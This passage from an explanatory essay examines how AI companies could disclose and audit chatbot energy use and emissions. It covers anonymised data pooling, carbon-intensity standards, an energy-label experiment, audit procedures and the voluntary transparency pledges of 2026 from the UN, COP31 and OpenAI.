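People have misread partial figures, multiplying medians to get totals and treating one unusual training experiment as typical of all AI. But companies haven't avoided this problem by withholding data. While OpenAI published nothing, de Vries's 3 watt-hours became the standard figure for ChatGPT, far above the one Altman later gave. To keep medians from being misread, companies could publish the mean as well.

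The white paper uses this history to argue that disclosure benefits the companies themselves. Laboratory tests often overstate the energy that a large service uses, so a company that publishes real figures would reduce the footprints its customers report. This is a good argument for a company with an efficient product, but it gives a company with unfavorable figures no reason to publish. That may help explain why Google and OpenAI have released figures for ordinary prompts while no developer has released a comparable figure for agents.

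### Pooling data anonymously

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who estimate American data centres' electricity use, found that technology companies, data-centre operators, utilities and hardware makers disclose too little for reasonable projections, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation quoted in FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint*. The researchers proposed anonymised data sharing as one way for companies to disclose more without giving up trade secrets.

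Five AI developers could each send a trusted body their yearly electricity use, for example 20, 15, 10, 4 and 1 terawatt-hours, and the body could publish only the total of 50. The largest developer could subtract its own figure and learn that its rivals used 30 between them, but not how much each one used. With only two contributors, each could work out the other's exact figure, and with three, one could closely estimate another's if the third were tiny. The leading AI developers are few enough for this to matter, especially if the body also published separate totals for chatbots, agents and training.

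Pooling suits the Berkeley researchers' purpose of projecting how much power data centres will need. It would also show how much of AI's electricity goes to chatbots, which satellite images and server shipments can't. But it couldn't show whether one chatbot is cleaner than another, and the average could conceal a company's bad figure.

Pooling also depends on companies choosing to take part. A 2024 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would have set up a voluntary reporting system and a consortium under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it didn't become law.

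### What the standards fix

The Green Software Foundation, an industry nonprofit, ratified a carbon intensity specification for AI in 2025. It extends an international standard for software, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, which calculates a score as:

**(E × I + M) ÷ R**

E is the electricity the software uses, I is the carbon intensity of that electricity, M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is the unit of service, such as a response, token or user. The calculation is similar to the footprint formula. The specification is useful because two people who follow it should count the same things.

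The choice of R, the unit that emissions are divided by, can reverse a comparison. Suppose a terse model answers a question in 200 tokens and causes 0.1 grams of CO2e, while a wordy model takes 1,000 tokens and causes 0.2 grams. The terse model's answer causes half the emissions, but its emissions per thousand tokens are 0.5 grams against the wordy model's 0.2. The white paper prefers tokens because businesses already log them for billing, but it acknowledges that this unit could favor wordy models. Emissions per completed task would be fairer, but nobody has an auditable measure of whether an answer was good.

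Other standards cover other parts of the calculation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, has 2026 guidelines, L.1801, for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems.

| Standard or test | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Green Software Foundation's AI specification | How a customer calculates a carbon score | Whether the developer supplies the data |
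| ISO 14044 | The order of preference among allocation rules | The choice when several rules seem reasonable |
| ITU's L.1801 | Guidelines for assessing an AI system's impact | Whether anyone publishes the result |
| Open Compute Project's hardware specification | Emissions from raw materials, transport and manufacture | Disposal, and how many years to spread the emissions over |
| AI Energy Score | A common test that gives each model a star rating | How efficiently a company serves the model in practice |

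None of these requires a developer to disclose its data, so the customer's calculation still depends on a number that the developer hasn't published. That may change slowly. According to the white paper, a working group revising the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Scope 3 rules has proposed software specifications that would cover AI services. The Business Council on Climate Change, a coalition of companies, has written guidance for businesses on asking their AI suppliers for environmental data.

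The white paper also lists fifteen items for developers to publish and marks four as essential: the model family, the energy per thousand tokens, the emissions per million tokens by both accounting methods, and the region where the model runs. Publishing these items would make it much easier for a business to calculate its own emissions. It wouldn't allow anyone to calculate ChatGPT's total, because the list includes neither the number of responses nor the year's electricity use. Rivals would learn the most from the second essential item, the energy per token for each model.

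### Energy labels and how people respond to them

An energy label would present the same measurements in a form ordinary users could understand. Labels are simple for light bulbs because buyers can compare bulbs that give the same light. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) gives the example of an old-fashioned bulb that needs about 75 watts to produce 1,000 lumens and an LED that needs about 11. A smaller language model also uses less energy, but its answers are usually worse, and most users can't tell by how much.

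Klesel and Messer tested how people handle that trade-off. They recruited 367 British adults through the paid-study website Prolific and excluded two who admitted to answering dishonestly. Each participant chose between two fictional models, both called GREGALE, and then used the chosen one. A control group of 192 saw only performance ratings of five stars and three stars. The other 173 also saw an energy grade in the style of the European Union's appliance label, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one. Both models were actually GPT-4o mini.

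Without the label, 4.7% of participants chose the efficient model. With the label, 39.3% did, about 13 times the odds. That is a very large effect for a small change to a screen. Telling households how their energy use compares with their neighbours' typically cuts it by only about 2%. (The paper's chi-square statistic of 269.63 is wrong. Its own counts give about 66, which is still very strong evidence of an effect.) Participants' concern for the environment made no detectable difference without the label, but more concerned participants responded more strongly to it.

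According to the white paper, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family uses three to four times as much energy as the smallest. If real users responded like the participants, the shift from 4.7% to 39.3% would cut the energy used for answers by about a quarter. Real savings would probably be much smaller, because the participants were doing a ten-minute task for £1 and a worse answer had no consequences for them. Klesel and Messer also expect a weaker effect outside the laboratory. More than 60% of the people who saw the label still chose the model graded F.

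As an unintended effect, people who chose the efficient model liked it less. Their median satisfaction score was 5.33, compared with 6.00 among those who chose the powerful model, and they rated its quality lower, at 5.00 compared with 5.33. Since both groups were using GPT-4o mini, Klesel and Messer attribute the difference to a placebo effect, in which people who expect less of a product experience it as worse.

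That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Participants picked their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how generously they score. The efficient model also had three stars alongside its B, and the stars may have lowered its scores. A fairer test of the label would assign people to a model at random and show some of them only the energy grade.

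Klesel and Messer also looked for moral licensing, where a virtuous choice makes people feel free to be less careful afterwards. Participants who chose the efficient model sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the others, and the two groups' prompts were about equally long. The study was far too small to detect a modest difference, so it is weak evidence on whether green labels would lead people to use chatbots more.

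A label that strong could also do harm if the grade were wrong. A grade based on laboratory tests of single requests might steer users away from a model that runs very efficiently in large batches. Many chatbots also choose a model for each question automatically, so a grade for the whole service could change whenever the company changed how it makes that choice. A useful label would need an expiry date and a grade measured under normal use.

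### How an audit would work

Outsiders can't make that measurement, so someone with access to the company's records has to check it. Suppose a company states that its chatbot used a mean of 0.4 watt-hours per response last year, including idle machines and data-centre overhead. An auditor would need to test three sets of records:

1. **Meters.** Engineers would compare the readings from the servers with the electricity bills for the building. If the server readings multiplied by PUE came to much less than the bill, the company would have left out some machines.
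2. **Request logs.** Specialists in computer systems would trace a sample of log entries back to real requests and check the total against another record, such as billing. They would also need a definition of a response, because an answer that the user regenerates could count once or twice, and an agent's 50 calls to a model could count as one response or 50.
3. **Allocation rules.** The auditor would check that the shares for all the products add up to the metered total. If the company had mixed its rules, as in the hypothetical cluster described earlier, an auditor with the whole ledger would quickly find the missing or double-counted electricity.

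For carbon, the auditor would also have to check where the requests ran and which grid factor the company applied.

Rented servers make energy use harder to audit because the developer keeps the usage logs but the cloud provider meters the electricity. Financial auditors have long had a way to handle a similar problem. When a company hires another firm to run its payroll, the payroll firm's auditor writes a report that the company's own auditor can rely on. A cloud provider's auditor could likewise certify how much electricity a developer's servers used. Apex, a verification firm, already checks the emissions figures that Amazon Web Services gives its customers, but those figures don't include emissions per token.

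The two levels of assurance in California's law differ in how much work the auditor does. For limited assurance, auditors mostly interview staff, compare figures with one another and look for anything odd, then report that nothing they saw suggests a serious error. For reasonable assurance, they also test the company's controls, trace samples back to meters and invoices, and give a positive opinion that the figure is fairly stated. Ernst & Young's "review" of Google's 2025 data provided limited assurance. A limited check would probably catch a figure in the wrong units, but it might well miss one that was 30% too low because it left out some idle machines. Reasonable assurance costs more and makes such an error much less likely, but not impossible.

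An auditor can confirm a ratio without revealing its parts. If the chatbot in the example used 600 gigawatt-hours for 1.5 trillion responses, the auditor would see both numbers, but the public would see only the mean of 0.4 watt-hours per response and the auditor's signed opinion. A company that didn't want to reveal its quarterly progress could instead publish a range, such as 0.3 to 0.5, and have the auditor confirm that the true mean fell within it. The number of responses stays secret only if the company doesn't also publish the 600 gigawatt-hours, because anyone could then calculate it by division. Since the number of responses is a weak secret, publishing both the total energy and the mean per response would be better.

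Auditing is the best answer to the trade-secret argument because the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and rivals never see the logs. But the white paper lists third-party assurance as optional. It should have higher priority for any ratio whose inputs stay private, because only an auditor can check that ratio independently.

Without an agreed standard, an auditor checks whether a figure meets the company's own written criteria, not whether those criteria are the right ones. Google's narrow figure of 0.10 watt-hours and its full figure of 0.24 could both receive a clean opinion, as could a median that leaves out most of the electricity. Audited figures from different companies are therefore comparable only if they follow the same standard.

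It's less clear whether audits reduce emissions. Brookings cites MIT research that found companies with independent assurance cut their total emissions by 7.5% a year. But companies that hire auditors may already have been planning cuts, and the big technology companies' total emissions have risen despite outside checks. For chatbots, the stronger reason for audits is that they would make the companies' figures believable.

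### The voluntary offers of 2026

Companies could start disclosing their energy and emissions data without waiting for a law, and three initiatives in 2026 encouraged them to. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at London Climate Action Week. He asked the big AI companies to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems, as Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI's Environmental Impact* (2026) reported. He also asked them to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030.

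If companies followed Guterres's request literally and published a footprint for each system, outsiders would have nearly everything they now lack, including a total for each chatbot. But a company could also respond with one total for all its AI, or with the sustainability report it already publishes. The request is not binding, and St. John's (2026) account of it, *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*, mentions no signatories, measurement method or penalty.

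The second initiative came from Türkiye, which hosted the COP31 climate talks in November. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* commits its signatories to support the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts, for example by using recognised standards and sharing data. The commitments are voluntary, "create no new obligations", and apply in line with national law on disclosure, so a company can sign and publish nothing. The ITU's launch announcement (2026) overstates the pledge when it describes signatories as committing to "measurable actions".

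The COP31 AI pledge launched with 90 endorsements, including nine from countries, the largest of which was South Korea. Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse it, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia didn't respond to the outlet's questions. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to a new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% from 2019 levels by 2030, which it could meet even if its total emissions grew. Alibaba was among the companies that disclosed no key environmental information in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the pledge would have achieved something if Alibaba now published an energy figure for its chatbot.

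The most promising part is an annex for governments. Countries that sign can tick an optional box to say that they will progressively ask AI providers for energy and environmental data, and aim to build these requests into their laws and purchasing rules. A developer that wanted a government contract would then have a commercial reason to provide the data, and a government could insist on an audited figure for the specific model it was buying.

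The World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) criticised the pledge for lacking accountability mechanisms and called for mandatory disclosure of AI companies' energy and water use. The pledge stays open for signatures until the COP32 climate talks at the end of 2027, when signatories will review progress for the first time.

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a National Community Compact for the places where it builds, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. It promised to publish its data centres' water and power use and largely stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills*. The announcement came two days after midterm elections in which Democrats, many of them critical of data centres, did well. OpenAI also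 offered to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades that its campuses need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that this offer covers future American campuses that the company owns and operates. If the reporting promise has the same limits, it leaves out the rented servers that run much of ChatGPT today.

OpenAI has made more specific promises for particular places. For its project in Pike County, Ohio, which the energy company SB Energy is developing, OpenAI says it will publish an annual report on local hiring, community investment, water use and project-related energy use. In an August letter about its Texas projects, OpenAI (2026) offered the state and local communities "accurate and timely information" on electricity and water, but this does not clearly commit it to publishing that information.

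Site reports would be most valuable for water, because shortages are local and a company-wide average hides them. Local officials who are free to talk might be just as useful, since they often learn how much power and water a developer has asked for long before the site opens. For carbon, a campus's location and yearly electricity use would give a good location-based estimate if OpenAI also reported any gas it burned on site.

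The reports would help much less with estimating chatbots' energy use. A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt campus running at 80% of capacity would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year. Outside estimates put a year of ChatGPT's text prompts at 310 to 463 gigawatt-hours, only 4–7% of that, so the campus total would show almost nothing about how much electricity the prompts used. OpenAI would also have to report how much of each campus's electricity went to answering ChatGPT users and how much to training and other customers. The list of topics for Pike County doesn't include that breakdown.

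For now, little besides its reputation holds OpenAI to these promises. The company says it will work with Ohio residents and officials on a local compact containing specific public measures. If a county wrote the yearly report into a permit or tax agreement, with a deadline and an outside check of the meters, OpenAI couldn't quietly drop the report after a bad year.
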